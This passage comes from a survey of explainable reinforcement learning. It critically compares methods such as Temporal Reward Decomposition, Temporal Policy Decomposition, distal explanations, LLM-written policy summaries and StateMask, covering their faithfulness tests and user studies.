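Towers and colleagues recover the timing of rewards with Temporal Reward Decomposition, in which the network outputs N + 1 numbers for each action instead of a single Q-value. For i < N, the number xᵢ is the reward expected i steps from now, multiplied by γⁱ. The last number, x_N, is the discounted sum of expected rewards from step N onward. The numbers add up to the Q-value because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. The agent still takes the action with the highest total.

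After a step with reward r, training moves each output towards a target:

target for x₀ = r

target for xᵢ = γxᵢ₋₁(s′, a*), for 0 < i < N

target for x_N = γ[x_{N−1}(s′, a*) + x_N(s′, a*)]

The loss is the average squared difference between the outputs and their targets. In effect, the rule discounts the list for the next state and moves every entry one place later. Suppose N is 3, γ is 0.9 and the agent is about to receive a reward of 10. Its list is (10, 0, 0, 0). One step earlier the list is (0, 9, 0, 0), and two steps earlier it is (0, 0, 8.1, 0). Three steps earlier it is (0, 0, 0, 7.29). The reward is now part of the remainder, so the list no longer shows when it will arrive.

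The targets add up to r + γQ(s′, a*), the ordinary Q-learning target. Towers and colleagues also tried training on the total alone, but the individual entries did not converge to the right values. This is expected, since many different lists have the same total.

They applied the method to existing agents for Atari games. The new agent first trains on the old agent's recorded play, with an extra term that rewards it for matching the old agent's choices, and then continues to learn in the game. With N = 25, one training run gave these scores:

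| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Retraining therefore didn't lower the score, although a single run with additional training isn't evidence that the new output improves play. Speed fell by about 10%, from 274 to 248 steps per second. The totals of the new lists were also close to the original agent's Q-values. But scores and totals don't show whether the individual rewards arrive at the predicted times.

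The individual predictions look reasonable in the published examples, which use N = 40. In one Space Invaders position, the agent predicts a reward every 8 or 9 steps. The peaks at 6 and 15 steps are sharp, and later ones spread over several steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers compared firing now with doing nothing. The agent predicts a reward slightly sooner if it fires, and after that the two lists of predictions agree. The lists show that waiting delays the reward without losing it, whereas the difference between the Q-values would show only that firing is slightly better.

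The agents use a discount factor of 0.99, so if rewards arrive at a steady rate, about two thirds of the Q-value comes from rewards after the first 40 steps (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). Researchers can extend the range by letting each output cover several steps. For example, 6 outputs covering 5 steps each reach as far as 30 single-step outputs, but with less precise timing. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, names environments with very sparse rewards as the method's main limitation.

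Towers also tested whether people could use these predictions to work out what an agent was trained to do. He trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man with different reward functions and asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal from four options. Participants chose correctly 34.9% of the time when given a language model's summaries of the predicted rewards, and 53.0% of the time when given videos of the agent's past behaviour in similar situations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated the summaries lowest for ease and understanding.

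The poor result doesn't show that the predictions are unfaithful, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave against judging faithfulness by how well people perform. Participants may have done poorly partly because they had to identify the source of each reward, which the lists don't show. A predicted reward in 15 steps, for example, could come from eating a pellet or a ghost.

### Learning the outcomes of a finished policy

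A method that predicts events as well as rewards can make that distinction. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, let the user define an outcome o. They then learn

Oₕ(s, a) = E[oₕ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π],

the expected outcome h steps after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π. If o is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, Oₕ is the probability of the event at that step. Predicting "opens the door" and "opens the chest" as separate events would tell apart the earlier rooms A and C, whose rewards arrive at the same step.

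The predictions come from fixed-horizon temporal difference learning, which learns a separate total for each length of future. Let Qₕ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of the outcome over the first h steps, with Q₀ = 0. After each step, the method applies the update

Qₕ(s, a) ← Qₕ(s, a) + α[o + γQₕ₋₁(s′, a′) − Qₕ(s, a)],

where a′ is an action drawn from the policy under study. The estimate for five steps therefore learns from the estimate for four, and so on down to zero. Subtracting neighbouring totals isolates a single step:

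Oₕ = (Qₕ₊₁ − Qₕ)/γʰ.

Ruggeri and colleagues set γ to 1 for these predictors. If the expected number of pickups is 0.1 over the first four steps and 0.6 over the first five, the probability of a pickup on the fifth step is 0.5.

The training data can include actions that the policy would not take, so the method can predict what would follow a rejected action. This lets a person ask why the agent chose one action over another. The policy stays unchanged, so the explanation does not reduce the agent's performance. For predictors stored as tables, Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the data cover every state–action pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. They list a learning rate of 0.1 with no schedule, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to their experiment if that rate stayed constant.

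The experiment uses a taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a fixed destination. Picking up the passenger earns 10 points and dropping them off earns 20. Each move subtracts 1 point and uses 1 unit of fuel, and running out of fuel subtracts 100 points. Traffic blocks each move with probability 0.1, which wastes the fuel. The researchers trained the policy for 500,000 steps, then trained one predictor for each of six events, using 5 million steps and a horizon of 30.

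The method predicts different behaviour for two starting states that differ by one unit of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi is likely to make the pickup in steps 4 to 5 and the drop-off in steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it probably refuels in steps 4 to 12, and the pickup and drop-off come after step 18. The comparison shows the fuel level at which the policy changes from driving directly to refuelling first. The predictions for 10 units also include some chance of refuelling, because the taxi heads for the petrol station if it meets traffic early.

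Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictors against exact probabilities, calculated from the rules of the task, for every state the policy reached in 10,000 episodes. The root-mean-square errors were small, between about 0.002 and 0.024, but the largest errors for actions the policy chose ranged from 0.12 for drop-offs to 0.28 for traffic and moves. For actions it rejected, the largest errors reached 0.44 for drop-offs and 0.78 for moves.

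The averages may overstate how accurate the predictors are in the cases that matter, because most events almost never happen at most steps, so a predictor that always output zero would often be nearly right. Explanations that compare actions also depend on predictions for the rejected actions, where the largest errors are usually higher than for the chosen action. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. The evidence supports that for typical predictions in this small task, but a person reading a single plot cannot tell whether it contains one of the large errors. The paper suggests adding confidence intervals in future work. It also reports that the errors are mostly underestimates, because every total starts at zero and cannot become accurate until the shorter totals do.

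### Where the missing information comes from

Ruggeri and colleagues explain a policy after its training has finished. This is compatible with Yau and colleagues' theorem, though it seems not to be, because the predictors learn from the policy itself and from 5 million further steps in the environment. Towers and colleagues retrain the network, and they state that their equation can compute the Q-value from the list but not the reverse.

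*TalkToAgent* (2025) splits Q-values by time without further training by running a simulation model forward from the current state and action. The paper acknowledges that such a model may not exist in practice. It says the other two methods retrain the agent, but only Temporal Reward Decomposition does. All three methods get the timing from a source other than the finished agent's Q-values.

### Beliefs and outcomes

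What an explanation can be faithful to depends on where its information comes from. Suppose the door agent learned in rooms where the key fits the lock, and someone then changes the lock. The agent's Q-value for walking to the key is still 0.86, and its own estimates, split by time step, still include a reward at step 15. A predictor trained on the policy's behaviour in the changed room gives, for every step, a zero probability of opening the door.

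Both descriptions are correct. The reward at step 15 explains why the agent walks to the key, and the owner can tell from the zero probability that the trip will fail. But giving the zero probability as the agent's reason would imply that the agent fetches the key knowing it is useless.

A table-based belief map describes what the agent has learned to expect, including its errors, whereas Temporal Policy Decomposition describes what will happen under the policy. Its predictions depend only on the policy and the environment, so two agents that act identically in every state get the same explanation even if their estimates differ. One taxi might refuel at 9 units because it has learned the true risk of traffic, and another because it greatly overestimates the penalty for running out of fuel. The exact probabilities that Ruggeri and colleagues used as their reference come from the rules of the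 task, so an explanation that matched them perfectly would not show which of the two taxis it described. Verbal accounts that draw on separately trained predictors have the same problem.

A partial check is to add up the predicted rewards, discounted as in the agent's training, and compare the total with the agent's Q-value. A large gap means the agent's estimate or the predictor is wrong, or important rewards lie beyond the horizon. A match is less informative, because the Q-value could equal the total even if it reflects rewards at different times from those predicted.

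This weakness also affects the use of a retrained agent to explain the original. Towers suggests that an agent with Temporal Reward Decomposition can either replace the original agent or explain it, because the two have similar Q-values and scores. An agent used only for explanation is a surrogate model, like a distilled student, and the similar totals do not show whether the original agent's estimates relied on the same rewards at the same times.

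Even the retrained agent acts on the total of the entries, so the timing of rewards has no separate influence on its choice. Moving 0.5 from one entry to another changes neither the total nor the action. Lowering one entry does lower the total and may change the action, so the list easily passes an intervention test, much as a concept bottleneck does. The list is a faithful breakdown of the estimate that the agent acts on, but it is not evidence that the agent compared an early reward with a late one when choosing.

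The list also doesn't show that the agent looked ahead. For the far cell of the three-cell corridor, the new method would store (0, 0, 0.81, 0) instead of 0.81, which adds the delay before the reward but not the path to it. Walling off the door would show whether the door agent's predicted reward at step 15 depends on the door being reachable or only on seeing a key.

### Averages over different futures

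All these methods predict averages, and an average over several possible futures may not match any of them. In another of the taxi examples, a taxi that moves south has a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. The penalty is 100 points, so its expected contribution at that step is about −50, but on any single drive the taxi either runs out and loses 100 points or carries on without the penalty.

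Predicting the probability of the event solves this problem, but the predictions still treat each step separately. Suppose one agent collects 10 points at both step 2 and step 4 half the time, and nothing otherwise. Another always collects 10 points exactly once, with step 2 and step 4 equally likely. At each of these steps, both agents have a 0.5 probability of a reward and an expected reward of 5, but only the first agent risks ending with nothing. Ruggeri and colleagues propose predicting full distributions of future outcomes, but separate distributions for each step would also be identical for these two agents, so telling them apart requires probabilities for whole sequences of outcomes.

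The simulation method in *TalkToAgent* shows only the most probable sequence, which is at least a future that can happen. Ruggeri and colleagues object that it may leave out much of what could happen. In the taxi task, the most likely sequence of ten moves has no traffic, and its probability is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Showing several simulated drives would cover more possibilities and keep each drive's events together, although a small sample could easily miss a rare accident.

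## Explanations that say what an action makes possible

A forecast of events doesn't show how one event depends on another. The taxi predictors give the pickup and the drop-off separate probabilities at each step, so the reader has to know already that the drop-off is impossible without the pickup. People tend to state this kind of link when they explain an action, for example by saying that someone is buying flour because they are going to bake a cake.

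Psychologists call one version of this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water left by a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal et al., 2020) builds such chains for agents. Each chain starts with the agent's present action (A), followed by a predicted later action that it enables (B), called the distal action, and ends with the agent's goal (C).

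### How people explain an agent

Madumal and colleagues first studied how people explain an agent's behaviour when given no template. They showed 30 people agents playing StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train soldiers and attack. A third of the participants only watched, and the others also read one of two kinds of automatic explanation. Over eight rounds, each participant predicted an agent's next action and then explained its behaviour in their own words, which gave 240 explanations.

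The researchers labelled the ideas in each explanation. References to actions and to features of the game were the most common, followed by references to time. One participant described an opportunity chain, writing that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack.

Madumal and colleagues conclude that participants' explanations mostly referred to a future action. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because that label covers any reference to time, including a remark that the agent should train marines "right away". Participants also wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, which would encourage them to write about the future. The study does show that people readily explain agents this way.

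### From barracks to marines to attack

The StarCraft agent has four actions, including building barracks, training marines and attacking. The researchers drew a causal graph of the game by hand. Its nodes are quantities, such as the number of barracks and the number of the agent's units, and each arrow is labeled with the action through which one quantity affects another. For example, barracks increase the number of units only through the action "train marine". The arrows lead to the quantities that earn rewards, enemy units destroyed and enemy buildings destroyed.

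An earlier method from the same group took explanations from the graph alone, using equations fitted to predict how each quantity changes. Madumal and colleagues point out that these equations describe the game, so they show why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it. The new method therefore adds a surrogate model, a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. It limits the tree to one leaf per action, so the StarCraft tree reaches an action after at most three yes-or-no tests.

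Suppose the agent trains a marine and a person asks why it didn't build barracks. The method answers in four steps.

1. It nudges the values that the tree tests until the tree would choose barracks. In the published example, the tree would do so if the agent had 5 units instead of 10.
2. It follows the graph from "build barracks" to the rewards and keeps only the tested quantities that lie on that path. The number of units does, so it stays. The end of the path supplies the goal.
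3. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, reads the agent's recent states and actions and predicts the distal action. Here it predicts an attack.
4. If the graph also places that action on the path from "train marine", a template puts the parts into a sentence.

The resulting explanation is that the agent has fewer units than the optimal 18, so it trains a marine to enable an attack, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings. The earlier method would say only that the agent trains a marine to have more units, with the same goal. (The paper doesn't explain how 18 relates to the 5 and 10 in its own example.)

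The word "enable" fits some links better than others. An agent can't train marines until it has barracks. But an agent with 10 units can presumably attack already, so one more marine only makes the attack stronger. The recurrent network can't distinguish these two cases, because it learns which actions tend to follow which. Only the hand-drawn graph represents one action as depending on another.

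### A surrogate can be right for the wrong reason

Madumal and colleagues measured how often the surrogate chose the same action as the agent over 100 episodes after training, in StarCraft and five standard test problems. They describe this rate of agreement as a measure of the surrogate's faithfulness.

| Task | Best version of the earlier method | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 94.7% | 97.4% |
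| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The StarCraft figure is high for a tree with three questions, but the paper doesn't report how accurate it would be to always guess the agent's most common action. A tree of unlimited size did worse on StarCraft, at 86.0%, possibly because the trees learned from data recorded while the agent was still training, so a larger tree could also copy behavior that the agent later dropped.

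These percentages describe only the tree. The paper gives no separate accuracy for the recurrent network, which supplies the part of the explanation about the future. Even a perfect score for both wouldn't show why the agent trained marines. Marines can attack the enemy's base or defend the agent's own. An agent that trains them for defence and attacks later, once it has a surplus, would produce the same sequence of actions as one that trains them for the attack. The graph has no path that ends in defence, so the explanation would name the attack in both cases. Making attacks impossible would help distinguish the two agents, as walling off the door does for the door and key agents.

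Another problem is that the step that consults the graph removes any quantity that the tree tests but the graph treats as irrelevant to the action. The researchers regard this as an improvement, but an agent may rely on something irrelevant, as the Pong agents do when they follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. If the tree detected such a habit, this step would delete it from the explanation.

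The researchers drew a graph by hand for every test problem, and they acknowledge that this may become infeasible in larger domains.

### Testing the explanations on people

The main user study had 90 participants and three custom scenarios. In the adversarial scenario, the agent attacks an enemy base. In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and brings it home. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant put up a series of structures that leads to an elite unit. Each participant saw every scenario, one with no explanation, one with the earlier causal explanations and one with the distal explanations, and answered four questions about each. These are the shares of correct answers:

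| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did better than no explanation in every scenario, but they beat causal explanations by a statistically significant margin only in the collaborative one. The paper gives the score for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario as both 53% and 50%, but its test statistics match 53%.

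Satisfaction ratings followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, 40% of ratings gave distal explanations full marks for completeness, compared with 20% for causal ones, and the gaps for sufficiency, satisfaction and understanding were about as large. In the rescue scenario, the two kinds of explanation scored nearly the same. In the adversarial scenario, only the difference in sufficiency was significant, at 56% against 40%.

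Participants in the collaborative scenario also had a different task, which was to choose what they themselves should do to help the agent. In the other two scenarios, they predicted what the agent would do next. Someone who learns which structures must come before others can choose well without knowing how the agent decides. The large gain therefore shows that people can use information about what an action makes possible. Like the grandmasters' improvement on AlphaZero's puzzles, it could have occurred even if the agent chose its actions in some way other than the one explained.

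### Tracing each source of reward

A method from 2022 needs no hand-drawn graph. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, make up for the information missing from Q-values by training additional networks, called influence predictors, alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. For source c, the target is

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ maxₐ′ U_c(s′, a′),

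where r_c is the reward from that source alone. The absolute value makes a penalty count as strongly as a prize.

When a person asks why a robot went down instead of up, the method simulates both routes and compares the average influence of each source along them. If the stairs have more influence on the upper route, the explanation is that going up risks a fall and going down seems safer.

The maximum in the formula complicates the meaning of "influence". For a penalty, the action that maximises U_c is the one that leads most directly into the danger, so the predictor estimates how quickly the agent could reach the stairs, whether or not it ever would. The stairs have a high influence on a route that passes them, even if the agent always walks past safely and loses no reward. If the agent took the other route for an unrelated reason, the explanation could still mention the stairs.

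Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested faithfulness in a grid world by subtracting each action's negative influences from its positive ones and checking whether the agent chose the action with the highest total. The agent did so in 72% of cases, and a classifier trained on the same influences reached 76%. Agreement was 83% in the region where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, which covered at least 20% of the environment. That 20% is one of the few coverage figures in the literature on explaining agents.

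The researchers attribute the errors elsewhere to sparse training data. The discount factors may also contribute. The paper lists 0.99 for the agent and 0.5 for the influence predictors, which by the usual rule of thumb gives horizons of about 100 and 2 steps. At 0.5, a penalty of 1 has an influence of 0.125 from four steps away and 0.06 from five, so the region with better agreement is roughly the area within four steps of a danger or the goal.

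A second test used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game based on Minecraft, with 15 influence predictors for achievements such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. The influence of an achievement rises until the agent obtains it and then drops, so a plot of the influences shows the order in which the agent works towards its goals. Over nine runs, the combined influences differed from the agent's value estimates by an average of 3.13%.

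This close match mostly confirms that the parts add up. The predictors learn from the agent's own play and use the same discount factor, so their sum should equal the agent's value estimate if training works. As with rewards split by time step, errors in two parts can cancel. One part also dominates the total, because finding a diamond earns 50 points and no other achievement earns more than 1. With a diamond ten steps away and a discount factor of 0.95, the diamond contributes about 30 points. An error of 3.13% of that is 0.94 points, so a predictor for another achievement could be almost entirely wrong without producing a larger error.

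The user study had 81 participants and used the grid world. In the first episode, the researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after the participant had predicted the agent's route, so that the prediction was always wrong. Participants then predicted the route in two more episodes. Of those who saw Experiential Explanations, 86% got both right, compared with 67% of those who saw average Q-values, 63% of those who saw a heat map of values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between Experiential Explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. Experiential Explanations also named the dangerous objects, which the heat map and the Q-values did not, and knowing which objects are dangerous is enough to predict the route.

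### Explaining a text game afterwards

Many actions in text adventures become useful much later. In *Zork*, the player gets no reward for picking up a lamp early on but needs it later to get through a dark place. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents an agent that plays such games and explains its actions in two ways. An immediate explanation lists the facts that the network weighted most when it chose an action, such as "egg is interactable". A temporal explanation selects the later steps that the action was needed for.

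To find these steps, the method records 300 games played by the trained agent. For an action A and a later step B, it estimates P(A | B), the share of games containing B that also contain A. "Take egg" appears in every game that contains "open egg", so the probability is 1, and opening the egg becomes a candidate reason for taking it. One filter then keeps only the steps that a language model trained on human games would predict, and another keeps only those that share an object or a place with A or matter for the score.

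A high P(A | B) shows that the agent regularly does A before B, but a useless habit would also produce a high value. If the agent opened a mailbox at the start of every game, P(open mailbox | B) would be 1 for every later step B. The filters may remove many such pairs, but the language model does so based on what a human player would do, which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. The method also fails when many routes lead to the same place, because no single step appears in most of the games.

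Participants read a game transcript and rated both kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Temporal explanations scored significantly higher on whether the reader could understand the sequence of actions given the goal. The two kinds scored similarly on confidence, human-likeness, ease of understanding and readability. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether either kind agreed with the agent's policy.

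### Summaries written by language models

More recent methods give a language model a record of the agent's behaviour and ask it to write the explanation. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) converts 50 episodes into text and has GPT-4 Turbo summarise the agent's policy. The paper tests the method on seven agents in small grid worlds, where some of the agents have to find a key and unlock a door.

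Six expert researchers watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the generated summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82% of the points in the generated summaries, counting partial matches as half. The experts sometimes noticed different things. For one agent that fetches a key, the summary covered 50% of one expert's points and 92% of another's. The experts saw only the agents' behaviour, so their agreement with a summary can't confirm a claim about what the agent computed.

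In a study of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the language model's written summary to a video of selected moments. The two groups did about equally well at matching a summary to the right agent. One participant liked that the text explained why the agent sometimes turned unexpected corners. But the model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons in the text were inferred.

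Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, could check the reasons because they wrote the agents' rules themselves. In their search-and-rescue game, an engineer following the "Rescue" strategy clears rubble as soon as it can, and one following "Search" explores every room first. In some states, both engineers would make the same move and differ only on the next one. These ambiguous states resemble the room with the key and the door.

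GPT-4 explained the moves from one of three inputs. The first was the path through a decision tree fitted to the agent, the second a sample of the agent's states and actions, and the third no information about its behaviour. A person then checked 20 explanations of each kind, with these results in the ambiguous states:

| Input | Rescue: strategy correct | Rescue: next action predicted | Search: strategy correct | Search: next action predicted |
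|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| States and actions | 60% | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| No behaviour data | 70% | 80% | 0% | 30% |

GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was following Rescue, even when given examples of the Search agent's behaviour. The decision path corrected this by showing that the agent checked for unexplored rooms and ignored the rubble. This is good evidence that a surrogate can help to recover the right strategy. However, when a Search agent was heading for something several steps away, explanations based on the decision path named the strategy correctly in 90% of cases but the specific goal in only 25%. The agents also followed handwritten rules, which a decision tree can probably imitate more easily than a deep network's policy.

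In a study with 29 participants, these explanations helped people predict the next action about as well as a human expert's explanations. But participants didn't prefer them to the explanations based on raw states and actions, and couldn't reliably detect invented facts. Some knew that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy and still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent. Zhang and colleagues state that nothing guarantees their explanations represent the agent's actual decision process.

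### Measuring agreement with the agent

Recent work on surrogates, including *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026), still relies on fidelity to the agent's actions. The SILVER study also asked people to infer actions in Ms. Pac-Man, but marked their answers against the surrogate's choices. A participant could therefore be marked correct for predicting the surrogate's action in a state where the agent would act differently.

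*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests the explanation itself. A language model reads an input, the studied system's output and the explanation, then predicts what the system will do in new situations. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. This is closer to a proper prediction test, because an explanation that names the wrong purpose should lead to wrong predictions when that purpose affects what the system does.

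The score needs a baseline, though, because the language model may predict well from its own assumptions. In Zhang and colleagues' ambiguous Rescue states, GPT-4 correctly predicted the next action 80% of the time from explanations written without any data on the agent's behaviour. The decision path raised accuracy by only 5 percentage points in those states, but from 30% to 90% in the Search states, where GPT-4's assumption was wrong.

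## Finding the decisive steps and subgoals in an episode

Many of an agent's actions don't affect the result of an episode. In Pong, while the ball flies towards the opponent, the agent can move its paddle at random and still be ready in time. But when the ball is about to arrive, one wrong movement can lose the point. A researcher may therefore want to know which actions mattered before asking why the agent acted as it did.

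*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask network, to find steps where a random action can replace the agent's own without changing the expected total reward. The steps where the mask network keeps the agent's action count as important.

### Masking as many steps as possible

At each step, the mask network reads the state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts as usual. If it outputs 1, a random action different from the agent's choice takes its place. The agent's policy stays fixed throughout. If η is the expected discounted total reward, training solves

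minimise |η(masked agent) − η(agent)|, with an average masking rate of at least c.

Without the minimum rate c, the network could bring the difference to zero by never masking anything. After training, the probability that the network does not mask a state is that state's importance score. The method needs only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so it also works without access to the agent's activations or value function.

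In ten games, masking changed the expected reward by between 0% and 15%, and by 5.2% on average. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the share of steps masked in each game. In practice, a bonus for masking replaces the minimum rate, and Cheng and colleagues list a bonus of zero for five of the ten games, including StarCraft II. In those five games, the objective doesn't reward masking, so a small change in reward could arise partly because the network seldom masks.

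### A simpler objective and its assumption

The successor method aims to improve agents that have stopped learning, by restarting their training from important states. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the mask's training by assuming that in every state a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Masking then can't raise the expected reward, so the absolute value becomes unnecessary. The mask network can simply maximise

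R′ = R + αm,

where R is the ordinary reward, m is 1 when the network masks a step and 0 otherwise, and α is a small bonus. This cut training time by 16.8% on average, and the importance scores did about as well in tests as those of the original method.

Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption by saying a trained agent performs much better than a random one. That is true over a whole episode, but the assumption has to hold in every state, and it fails wherever the agent makes a bad enough mistake. If an agent reliably steers into a wall at one corner, a random action there is an improvement. The new objective then rewards the network for masking the step that caused the failure, which marks that step as unimportant.

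In its appendix, *StateMask* had already tested a version that maximises the masked agent's reward, using weaker agents, most of them taken from halfway through training. In the board game Breakthrough, masking changed the expected reward by 28.6% with this version, compared with 12.9% with the original objective. The change was also larger with this version in the other three games, and the importance scores were less faithful. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the problem described above, that the mask can replace an agent's losing moves to secure a win. *RICE* is meant for agents that still make mistakes, so this problem matters more for it than the similar average scores suggest.

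One of its examples shows that such a score can be hard to interpret. A simulated car crosses two lanes and hits another car, and the method marks the lane change as the critical step. Under the new objective, a high score means that random driving at that point would have been worse on average. The method may therefore have marked the lane change because random driving in traffic is dangerous, even if the lane change didn't cause the crash.

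### Predicting the result from the whole episode

The earlier *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) finds important steps without disturbing the agent. It collects many episodes and fits a model that predicts the final reward of each. A recurrent network turns every step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that shares information between similar cases, then relates steps to one another and episodes to one another. The last stage is a weighted sum with one weight per time step, and the weights serve as importance scores. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) also first predicts the result, but from video, then masks parts of the input to see which ones the prediction depends on.

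A step can predict the result without having caused it. In a lost round of Pong, EDGE marks the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball. Those steps predict the loss almost perfectly, but well before then, the agent may already have been too far out of position to save the point. Guo and colleagues interpret the example as an agent caught out of position, but the scores don't show when the agent went wrong.

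In its basic form, EDGE also gives a particular step, such as step 40, the same weight in every episode. One refinement adds steps that are strongly correlated with the important ones in a given episode, and a variant of the method lets the weights differ between episodes. In every version, the scores describe a surrogate model of how episodes end, so they need to be tested on the agent itself.

### Disturbing the important steps

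Guo and colleagues devised the test that the later papers also use. It takes the top-ranked steps in an episode, such as the top 10%, and finds the longest unbroken run among them. The researchers replay the episode up to the start of the run, force random actions until its end, and then let the agent finish the game. In the version that Cheng and colleagues use, the fidelity score is

log(d/d_max) − log(l/L),

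where d is the size of the change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the run and L the length of the episode. A high score means that disturbing a short stretch changed the reward a lot.

The formula gives the same score to some very different results. Disturbing 10% of an episode and changing the reward by the maximum scores 2.3 with natural logarithms, and so does disturbing 1% and changing the reward by a tenth of the maximum. The test also disturbs only the longest run, so if a method correctly identifies two separate turning points, one of them is not tested. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several runs in future work.

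StateMask had the highest score in all ten games at every setting from 10% to 40%. In a related experiment that is easier to interpret, the researchers forced random actions at the steps each method ranked highest and measured how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell. Two of the rival methods rank states using the agent's value estimates, one by the state's value and the other by the gap between the best action's Q-value and the average Q-value.

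| Game | Steps disturbed | EDGE | State value | Q-value gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong | 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Breakthrough | 10% | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| Breakthrough | 30% | 26.3 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 98.3 |
| StarCraft II | 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
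| StarCraft II | 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

StateMask's lead is large in Breakthrough and in Pong at 10%. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated humanoid tries to run past a blocker, its lead over the two value-based methods disappears at 30%. In StarCraft II, disturbing 30% of the steps ruins the agent's performance whichever method chooses them, so that row can't be used to compare the methods. Even at 10%, the results there vary so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain.

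Results from separate papers are hard to compare. In their own You-Shall-Not-Pass experiment, Guo and colleagues disturbed the 30 steps that each method most often identified as important across 2,000 winning episodes. Disturbing the steps EDGE identified lowered the win rate by 35.1 points, compared with 33.9 for its closest rival, a difference well within the variation between runs. In Pong, EDGE had a much clearer lead, at 65.5 points against 30.3.

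The comparison also lacks steps chosen at random, which would show how much damage any disturbance does. Cheng and colleagues include them in *RICE*, where both mask networks had higher fidelity scores than random choice in all eight tasks. They also restarted training from states chosen by the mask or at random and measured how much the agent improved. In a driving task, random states gave 21% of the improvement that the mask's states gave, and in a network-defence task they made the agent worse. But in the four simulated-robot tasks, random states gave between 86% and 94% of the improvement, so most of the benefit there came from restarting in varied places and from the extra training rather than from knowing which steps were important.

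### When either of two actions would do

Suppose an episode has three steps. The agent takes a key from a table, then takes a spare key from a hook, and then unlocks a door for a reward of 1. Either key opens the door. At each step, the agent's only other option is to wait, so disturbing a step makes the agent wait.

| Steps disturbed | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Step 1 (first key) | 1 |
| Step 2 (spare key) | 1 |
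| Steps 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Step 3 (unlocking) | 0 |

If a researcher disturbs one step at a time, only the unlocking appears to matter. Each key looks unimportant, even though the agent needs one of them to open the door.

StateMask disturbs many steps in the same episode, so training can reveal that the agent loses the reward if it misses both keys. One of the best solutions is to mask step 1 and then, because the agent has no key, leave step 2 unmasked. But researchers read the scores from the agent's original episode, in which it already holds the first key when it reaches step 2. A well-trained mask network rates step 1 as unimportant because the spare key is still to come, and step 2 as unimportant because the agent no longer needs the spare. Both keys therefore get low scores, although each rating is correct on its own.

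Training might instead leave step 1 alone and mask step 2, making the first key look important and the spare unimportant. Both solutions mask one key and keep the full reward, so they score equally well on the objective. A simple check would be to replay the original episode and disturb all the low-scoring steps together. If the reward falls sharply, some of those steps matter jointly.

Another remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit. It starts with every step disturbed, restores the steps one by one, and averages each step's contribution over all possible orders. In this example it gives 1/6 to each key and 2/3 to the unlocking. The number of possible sets of disturbed steps grows quickly with the length of the episode, reaching about 10³⁰ for 100 steps, so researchers would have to estimate the average from samples.

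Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a good step and a bad step can cancel out. If one action gains a point and another loses one, masking both leaves the total unchanged, so the network can treat both as unimportant.

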